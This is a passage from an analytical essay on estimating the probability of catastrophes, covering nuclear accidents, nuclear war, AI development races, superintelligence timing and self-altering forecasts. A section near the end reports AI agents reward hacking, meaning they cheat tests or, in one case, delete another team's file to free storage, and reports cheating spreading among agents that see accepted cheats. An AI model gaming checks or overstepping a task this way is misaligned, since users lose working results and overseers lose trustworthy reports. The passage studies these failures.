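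#### Did the industry learn?

If each serious accident makes the next one less likely, the average past accident rate will overstate the current risk. After Three Mile Island, for instance, the nuclear industry introduced full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency procedures. Rose and Sweeting find little or no sign of learning in the core-melt record, but they would have struggled to detect it with so few events. Suppose the accident rate halved midway through a record of six accidents. We would expect four in the first half and two in the second, but that split often happens by chance when the rate hasn't changed.

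Smaller accidents provide more data. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities and studied those that cost at least $20 million. The yearly rate of these accidents per reactor has fallen since the 1970s. It dropped markedly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and has since been roughly stable at 0.2% to 0.3%. The decline is decent evidence that the industry learned, and the stable rate gives a usable base rate of about one such accident worldwide each year.

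The cost of those accidents is much harder to predict. After 1980 the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the most expensive accidents became relatively more common. In the later data, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if accidents can cost up to ten times as much. We can't tell from the record which estimate is right, because it contains no accident that large.

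Wheatley and colleagues put the chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima at 50% over 50 years, and warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". In a later paper with 216 events, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, they lengthened the period to between 60 and 150 years. They reply to critics that insurers' customers also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find statistical regularities. That is a fair defence of their rate for smaller accidents, but it is less persuasive for the largest ones, because insurers cap what they pay and leave the rest to governments.

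### Nuclear war: a few people decide

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a few people in each could order their use. With so few decision-makers, individual differences don't average out as they do among a country's drivers, where replacing one person has no visible effect on road deaths. Suppose that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1% under nine in ten of a country's leaders and 5% under the tenth. The long-run average is about 0.6% per year, but the risk is never close to that under any one leader, and replacing one leader could raise it fiftyfold.

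#### Estimates from the absence of nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The earlier survival calculation gave upper limits on the extinction rate over those 81 years. A forecaster also needs a starting belief about the rate to make a best estimate of the chance of nuclear use.

If every rate seems equally plausible at the start, the estimate after 81 years without nuclear use is 1/81, or about 1.2% per year, and the chance of at least one use in the next century is 55%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting belief, gives more weight to low rates and leads to estimates of 0.6% per year and 33% per century. Statisticians consider both reasonable when little is known, but neither accounts for arsenals, alliances or leaders.

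#### Estimates from near misses

The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), breaks one route to nuclear war into steps. He considers crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba:

1. Events that could start such a crisis happened three times in 50 years, or 6% per year.
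2. One of the three led to a full crisis, so he uses one third.
3. The chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is 10% to 50%.
4. The chance that this use leads to full-scale nuclear war is also 10% to 50%.

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% per year. The first two figures come from very small counts. The last two are judgements, and the whole 25-fold range comes from them. Even people who took part in the crisis disagreed about the odds of war. President Kennedy put them between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy thought they were closer to 1 in 100.

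*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different route, in which one side's warning system raises a false alarm, its leaders believe that an attack is under way, and they launch missiles in response. The model combines the rate of serious false alarms with the chance that leaders act on one, which is higher during a crisis. The median estimate of the risk is about 1% per year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Records of American false alarms provide some evidence for the rate. No leader has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm, so the estimate of the chance that leaders would do so depends mostly on judgement.

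In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) try to cover every route to nuclear war. They describe 14 scenarios and list 60 historical incidents that might have led to it, but don't calculate a total probability. The list is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but turning it into a rate is harder than it looks.

Suppose the 60 incidents were independent and each had the same chance, *q*, of ending in nuclear war. None did. At the standard of *L* = 0.1 used earlier for humanity's survival, *q* can be at most about 2.3/60, or 3.8%. Now suppose historians find another 60 incidents in the archives. The limit on *q* halves, but incidents turn out to have been twice as frequent. With *n* incidents in *T* years, the limit on the yearly rate of nuclear war is

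**(*n*/*T*) × (2.3/*n*) = 2.3/*T***

The number of incidents cancels out, leaving the same limit that we get from the absence of war alone.

People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same list of incidents, and the count alone isn't enough to tell who is right. Someone with independent reasons to think that each incident had a 1% chance of ending in war should double their estimate of the yearly risk when the list doubles. Someone who was already confident about the yearly risk should instead conclude that the safeguards must be better than they had thought, and each incident half as dangerous.

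Details of particular incidents can help more. In November 1979, a training program made a live American warning computer display a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked their satellites and radars, found no missiles, and cancelled the alert within minutes. Several independent checks still remained between the alarm and a launch. An incident during the Cuban missile crisis is more worrying. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from practice depth charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If those accounts are right, Arkhipov's judgement may have been the last safeguard against firing it.

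Counting the remaining safeguards can mislead because a severe crisis can weaken several of them at once, just as the tsunami disabled several of Fukushima's generators. In such a crisis, leaders expect an attack, officers have less time to check an alarm, and forces on both sides are on higher alert. Each side may also mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack and respond with more of its own, much as the walkers on the bridge reacted to its swaying in ways that increased it. The outcomes of peacetime false alarms are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after the same alarm during such a crisis.

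#### Estimates from experts

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked 110 specialists and 41 experienced forecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median answer was 5%, and the forecasters' was 1%. Spread evenly over 21 years, these are about 0.24% and 0.05% per year.

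Experts can use information that counts of past events omit, such as current tensions and new weapons. But nobody can check their accuracy on rare events decades away as they could check a weather forecaster's. Some experienced forecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but it is unclear whether they would be as accurate about a rare event two decades away.

| Method | Event | Chance per year |
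|---|---|---|
| No use since 1945, two starting beliefs | Any use of nuclear weapons in war | 0.6% or 1.2% |
| Hellman's crisis model | Full-scale war after a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| False-alarm model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler | Accidental war between the US and Russia | 0.02% to 7% |
| Specialists' median | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Experienced forecasters' median | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

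The rows describe different events, so their estimates can reasonably differ. For example, any use of a nuclear weapon must be at least as likely as a nuclear war that kills 10 million people. But the ranges are still very wide. If the rate stays constant for a century, the false-alarm model alone gives a chance of war anywhere from 2% to near certainty.

### Do wars follow a stable pattern?

Nuclear war has almost no past cases, so some researchers have turned to the record of wars in general. If wars of all sizes follow a stable pattern, we might be able to extend it to the largest ones, as volcanologists do with eruptions.

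The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, and that the absence of war between great powers since 1945 reflects real changes. He points to trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing distaste for war. If he is right, estimates based on older wars overstate today's risk.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb analysed about 2,000 years of conflicts, allowing for the unreliability of old death counts, and found no clear trend in the time between very large wars. They also point out that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. The average death toll over any quiet period will therefore usually be too low, because the rare war that would raise it probably hasn't happened yet.

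Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), which covers 95 better-documented wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war started about every two years on average, and the timing was consistent with a constant rate. Among the larger wars, one with ten times as many deaths was only about 3.4 times as rare, which is very close to the pattern for nuclear accident costs. Clauset calculates that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was a statistically significant change.

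Two world wars occurred in the 180 years that Clauset studied. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without another is roughly 41%. If the rate halved in 1945, the chance is roughly 64%. The long peace is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence that the rate fell, just as the 30 years without a flood were weak evidence in the earlier example.

Pinker replied to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism that he had never claimed a major war was impossible, or that the decline must continue. All four researchers accept that very large wars remain possible, and that the number of wars alone can't prove that the risk has fallen. Pinker's case depends on his explanations for the decline, such as trade and democracy. Those who accept them have a reason to forecast fewer wars, but they also have to predict whether these causes will last.

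A stable rate would be surprising given how much politics has changed since 1823, and it might be partly a coincidence. For example, the number of possible wars grew with the number of states, which could have hidden a fall in the risk for each pair of states. Even if the rate is stable, it may not apply to nuclear war. Leaders in 1914 could start a world war and reasonably hope to survive it. Nuclear weapons may make leaders more careful about starting a large war, but they also make the worst possible war much worse. Only one of the 95 wars, the Second World War, involved the use of nuclear weapons, and only one side had them.

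### When is a base rate usable?

A hazard that people create can have a good base rate if it meets five conditions:

1. **Events accumulate faster than conditions change.** Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes roughly 100 independent events. American roads supply 100 deaths in a day. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, with 388 reactors running, 100 core melts would take about 950 years, and nobody expects the industry to stay the same for that long.
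2. **The decisions are not closely linked.** If people copy one another, follow the same rule or react to the same signal, the record has to include times when they all acted together.
3. **No small group controls most of the risk.** Otherwise the rate can change as soon as one member changes their mind or leaves office.
4. **Nobody is deliberately working around the defences.** Terrorists look for weaknesses in airport security, while icy roads don't look for bad drivers.
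5. **The record includes events as large as the ones that matter.** A good count of small accidents gives the rate of small accidents. Extending it to disasters requires evidence that both have the same causes.

Road deaths meet all five conditions well enough. Costly reactor accidents come reasonably close to meeting the first four, but not the fifth. Stock market falls are common enough to count, but traders' decisions are linked. Nuclear war fails the first three and the fifth, and whether it fails the fourth depends on whether it starts with a deliberate surprise attack or a false alarm that no one intended.

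Even when a hazard as a whole has no usable base rate, some of its parts can still have one. Analysts can count false alarms in peacetime, failures of backup generators and tsunamis of a given height. They can use judgement only for the steps that lack a record, such as what a frightened leader would do with ten minutes to decide. The overall estimate will still be uncertain, but other people can see which numbers came from counting and argue about the rest.

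## How do developers' decisions and competition set the probability?

A few companies decide how long to test the most capable AI systems and when to release them, and each company watches the others. Six more months of testing may make a system safer but may let a rival release first. To estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, we therefore have to predict what developers will do as well as how their technology will behave.

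### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Only the first one matters, and precautions slow a team down. The model has five parts:

- **Capability (*c*):** each team's skill, a random number between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
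- **Safety (*s*):** the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **The winner:** the team with the highest *c* − *s*.
- **The outcome:** the winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- **Enmity (*e*):** how much a team minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

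Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, cutting to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

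The probability of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it was when both were fully safe. Both teams would prefer to return to full safety, but a team that did so alone would probably lose.

The same reasoning works for any number of teams, *n*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

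***s* = µ/(*en*)**

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
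|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, and less enmity makes it safer. More surprisingly, the race is also safer when teams don't know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake. Adding teams tends to narrow the gap between the top two.

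When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks. If capability matters enough, weak teams rarely win, and adding teams can even reduce the risk by making it more likely that at least one is strong. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

The model shows that the same technology can have a disaster probability of 0% or 80%, depending on who is racing and how they feel about losing. None of the model's percentages is an estimate of the real risk, because nobody has measured µ or *e* for AI companies.

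### What other models change

The race model fixes the number of teams. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri instead let teams decide whether to enter. Competing is expensive and the losers get nothing, so only the strongest teams take part. They conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, so the five-team column is less alarming if entry costs stay high.

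In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues replace the single contest with many rounds. Developers who skip precautions move faster, but they risk setbacks and may get caught. They tend to come out ahead if the race can be won quickly. If winning takes a long time, the setbacks add up, and the result depends much more on how large they are. The researchers find that private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and that in some long races society would benefit from more risk-taking. They therefore warn against applying the same rules to every kind of AI race.

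The assumption that safety always slows development is also doubtful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model, suggested that developers need some safety to make a system work in the real world at all. If, for example, each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the equilibrium becomes *s* = 2µ/(*en*). For teams that don't know anyone's capability, this has the same effect as halving enmity, and the risk falls from 50% to zero for two bitter rivals and from 80% to 60% for five. Research into precautions that slow developers less could therefore reduce the risk in two ways, by making systems safer and by weakening the reason to skimp on safety.

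Developers may respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole should. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 20%. If a new technique lowers the risk from 30% to 15%, the developer launches instead of waiting, and the immediate risk to everyone else rises from zero to 15%. Whether this is bad overall depends on what would have happened during the wait.

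### Why one developer's risk can't simply be multiplied

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If rivalry doubles each developer's risk, that chance rises to 18.3%. If each developer's risk is still 1% but all ten depend on the same flawed safety method, so that they fail together or not at all, the chance is close to 1%.

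We can't estimate the number of developers and the risk per developer separately, because adding an eleventh developer may change how the first ten behave. The shared failure has a low total probability, but every developer would fail at once and none would have a working system to help contain the damage.

In a race with only one winner, adding up the teams' risks is wrong for a different reason, which is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the first row of the table, five bitter rivals compete, and whichever team wins has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is therefore 80%, not the 99.97% that five independent risks of 80% would give.

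The risk also depends on which developer wins. When two teams in the model know only their own capability, the average team would cause a disaster 75% of the time if it won. The actual winner causes one 67% of the time, because it is the more capable team and can take more precautions and still win. An average over developers therefore overstates the risk here, though it would understate the risk if the winner were ahead because it skipped tests.

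#### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also cause harm without any rivalry, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates its benefits.

Suppose releasing a system would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer wants what is best for the world and estimates the value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A developer releases the system if its estimate is above zero. A single developer has a 16% chance of releasing it. With ten developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 82%.

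The developers could compensate by setting a higher bar. If all ten released only when their own estimate was above about 1.1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly releases would fall back to 16%. They could also decide by majority vote, since the chance that at least six of the ten wrongly favour release is about 0.2%.

Voting helps much less if the developers' errors are linked. If all ten trust the same misleading test, they will be right or wrong together, and a vote is no more accurate than one developer's judgment. The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If each of ten governments can veto a beneficial system, the most pessimistic government determines whether it goes ahead.

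### The risk a society would choose

No one is in charge in either the race or the curse. Economists have also asked how much risk a society would accept if it could decide as a whole.

Charles Jones considers this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes people 10% richer each year, with a 1% chance each year that it causes human extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it before stopping. A year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to well-being, the value of a year of life after *T* years is 6 + 0.1*T*, and the chance of surviving to enjoy it is exp(−0.01*T*). The product is largest when

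**0.1/(6 + 0.1*T*) = 0.01, so *T* = 40 years**

By then people, if they have survived, are about 55 times richer, and the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. If instead no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than about a sixth better than it is today, society stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Both cases have the same technology and yearly hazard, and differ only in how much people value extra wealth.

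Jones also finds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI can help people live longer, because longer life stays valuable even as extra consumption becomes less valuable.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model a society that can give up consumption for safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and the future more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate first rises, as new technologies create dangers, and then falls. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, because it gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

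Moving faster lowers the total risk if the danger is mostly a state risk, which builds up over time, and not a step risk. A dangerous period of 100 years with a hazard of 0.2% per year carries a total risk of 18%, and going through it twice as fast lowers that to 9.5%. But if going twice as fast also doubles the yearly hazard, the total stays at 18%, and if it triples the hazard, the total rises to 26%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell recognise that acceleration can add to the risk directly and that policy can fail, but they think these effects have to be extreme to reverse their result. Competition between developers is one way policy can fail, and the optimal planner in their model has no competitors.

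#### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years if it succeeds, since it might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance that a launch kills everyone is *x*, launching now increases life expectancy when

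**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Call the yearly death rate before launch *m*₀ and the rate after a successful launch *m*₁, and suppose the risk from launching falls at a constant rate *k*. To maximise life expectancy, society should wait until that risk has fallen to

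**(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)**

With a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's life expectancies, the best wait is about nine years if safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, and the risk at launch is then 19%. If safety work reduces the risk by 90% a year, the best wait is about 20 months, and the risk at launch is 1%. If it reduces the risk by only 1% a year, society should launch immediately, at 50% risk, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom reports the same pattern, with the longest waits at intermediate rates of progress.

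In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research speeds up once developers have the actual system to study. For many settings, the best plan is then to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. A developer in a race has the most to lose by pausing at this stage, since a rival may be only months behind. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving work underground or letting computing hardware build up until progress resumes in a sudden jump.

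The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, he criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for assuming that people care mainly about their own well-being. He thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches, a condition that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

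In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that he set aside the question of what would minimise existential risk. That is a large omission, because someone who gives weight to the many people who might live in future would wait far longer for a small reduction in risk. Expected years of life are also a questionable measure for people who care only about those alive today. By that measure, a gamble with a 96% chance of killing everyone and a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years is equivalent to killing 96% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each. Few people who might accept the gamble would call the certain killing a good policy.

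#### Surgery or an asteroid?

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, replied with a parable called "Asteroid of Immortality". According to the essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the parable treats superintelligence as an incoming asteroid and likens Bostrom's case for it to a cult's reasoning.

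Neither the surgery comparison nor the asteroid comparison supplies a base rate for the risk from superintelligence. The surgery comparison is right that doing nothing also has a downside. But a heart surgeon can usually quote a death rate from earlier operations on similar patients, and no one has launched a superintelligence before. A patient also consents to the risk of surgery, while a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. The asteroid comparison captures how little say most people have, but superintelligence, unlike a natural asteroid, arrives only if someone builds it.

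The essay argues that evidence won't settle the dispute soon. A year without a catastrophe fits both views, so it hardly changes the odds between them. The two sides may also interpret the same news differently. If a new model finds many unknown software flaws, one side may conclude that capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while the other sees a warning that will lead governments to act. The essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the disagreement. That is plausible while nobody has built superintelligence, but if people had lived alongside it for decades, the view that it kills everyone almost at once would be very hard to defend.

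### Does competition make developers less careful?

There is some direct evidence that competition weakens developers' safety precautions. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers only days to check its newest models for serious risks, after allowing months for earlier ones. People involved blamed competitive pressure. In the same month, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that governs its models' most dangerous capabilities. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change and checking that overall risk would not rise much. Even so, the policy ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its rivals, which is very close to the assumption in the race model.

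Shorter testing is weaker evidence than it looks, because better tools can do the same checks faster. Comparing similar developers under different amounts of competition would be more convincing, but there are too few leading developers to do this well.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance that competitive dynamics cause catastrophic harm within five years at 16.6% if organisations carry on as they are, and at between 5% and 10% with practical countermeasures. The experts therefore seem to think that a good part of the danger depends on choices people have yet to make. "Catastrophic" here includes a financial loss of $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of existential risk.

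Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is very safe, so competition doesn't always produce carelessness. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield explain that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but worry that these pressures may be too weak for AI, where customers can't easily judge safety and the law is still developing.

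Boeing's 737 MAX is an example of both forces. A US congressional investigation found that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model contributed to the design failures behind two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing faced severe penalties only after these deaths, when regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States, which cost the company many billions of dollars.

Adding liability to the race model lowers the risk. Suppose a team that causes a disaster loses 0.5 on top of its failed project. For two bitter rivals who don't know anyone's capability, the equilibrium safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the risk falls from 50% to 17%. If the extra loss is 1, the risk falls to zero. But a court can't take more than a company owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction, so liability should do more to prevent moderate disasters than the worst ones.

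Regulation doesn't have that limit, because it applies before the harm. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.9, the risk in the model would be at most 10%, however much the rivals disliked each other. The regulator would have to measure safety and enforce the minimum on every team that could win, because a rule that binds only some developers may put the others ahead.

Reputation gives developers more reason to fix a problem when customers can see it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat on their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the fiercest competitors in the industry. Companies that buy agents want them to do the job properly,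 so reducing cheating may help a developer win customers. A small chance of a global catastrophe is different, because customers don't notice it in daily use and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### What rates of cheating reveal about catastrophe

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's check without doing what the task was for. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

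OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, almost 80 times as often as Astra. Failure rates can differ widely even between models from the same developer, so a forecaster can't rely on a single rate for Google and needs to know which model people will use and for what.

These rates are useful for comparing agents on similar tasks, but much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often real work offers an opportunity to cheat, how much damage a cheat can do, and whether anyone stops it. If agents have cheated 10 million times without causing a catastrophe, then by the *L* = 0.1 standard used earlier, the chance of catastrophe per cheat is at most 2.3 in 10 million. At that upper limit, 100 million cheats next year would cause an average of 23 catastrophes. The record is therefore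 not reassuring when use grows that fast, though it isn't evidence that catastrophe is likely.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, many of which involve problems other than cheating. About 79% of the reported incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones, so the percentages are not rates for agents in general.

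Small failures could still be a warning about settings where more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) includes a headline quotation to that effect. Some evidence supports this, since in earlier experiments models that learned to cheat in training went on to cheat at unrelated tasks. But gaming a faulty test is very different from causing a disaster, and nobody knows how often the first leads to the second.

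Even small failures are hard to measure. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. Cheating can also make a model look less trustworthy.

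#### When agents copy each other

Rates measured on single agents may also fail to predict how groups behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which a total of 20,111 agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule, but they could also report the fault.

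When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If ten agents worked separately, each with a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be about 52%, and the chance that all ten did would be almost zero. If they can see each other's accepted work, one accepted cheat may be enough to lead most of the others to cheat.

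Catching the cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating did not always spread. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so how the models rank may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results don't show how often such outbreaks start in real work.

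Small design choices also had large effects. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who worked in teams with an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A single warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and a second warning to 2.

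## Can a forecast change the risk it describes?

When epidemiologists predict that hospitals will soon overflow, a government may close schools and bars, and the hospitals may then cope. The prediction fails because people believed it. Belief can also make a prediction come true, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. He described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

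Economists had worried about such reflexive forecasts before Merton. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did, and so make itself wrong. Morgenstern believed this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions of natural events.

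Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon the same year, writing about election forecasts. They agreed that publishing a prediction can change the outcome, but argued that a forecaster can allow for the change in advance.

### Finding a forecast that stays true

Suppose experts announce a probability *p* that some disaster will happen in the next ten years. The higher the number, the more people do to prevent the disaster, so the true risk after the announcement is

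**R(*p*) = 0.20 − 0.6*p***

If the experts announce 0%, nobody does anything and the risk is 20%. If they announce 20%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 8%. If they announce 8%, people do less and the risk is 15.2%. The only accurate announcement is the one that equals the risk it produces:

***p* = 0.20 − 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.20/1.6 = 12.5%**

Mathematicians call this a fixed point. The correct forecast is 20% if it is kept private but 12.5% if it is published.

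The experts could also find this number by trial and error, announcing a figure, measuring the resulting risk, and announcing that risk next. The middle column below shows the results if they start at 20%. The last column shows a stronger public response, R(*p*) = 0.30 − 1.4*p*, with a minimum risk of zero. The fixed point is the same, but the experts start closer to it, at 15%.

| Announcement | Weaker response | Stronger response |
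|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 15% |
| 2nd | 8% | 9% |
| 3rd | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| 4th | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| 5th | 13.5% | 22.1% |
| 6th | 11.9% | 0% |
| 7th | 12.8% | 30% |
| 8th | 12.3% | 0% |

With the weaker response, the announcements settle towards 12.5%. With the stronger one, each correction overshoots by more than the last, until the experts alternate between announcing no risk and a 30% risk. They are wrong every time, even though an accurate announcement exists.

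If the response is a straight line, R(*p*) = *a* + *bp*, the fixed point is *a*/(1 − *b*), and each round of revision multiplies the error by *b*. Repeated revision therefore approaches the fixed point only if *b* is between −1 and 1. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a more general version of this result for machine-learning models that developers keep retraining on data the models have influenced.

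Smaller corrections would help the experts in the last column. If they moved only halfway towards the measured risk each time, every round would cut their error to a fifth of its previous size. Experts could also calculate the fixed point after two announcements. In the middle column, announcing 20% produced a risk of 8%, and announcing 8% produced 15.2%. The straight line through those two points gives the fixed point. Hardt describes a similar shortcut for retraining.

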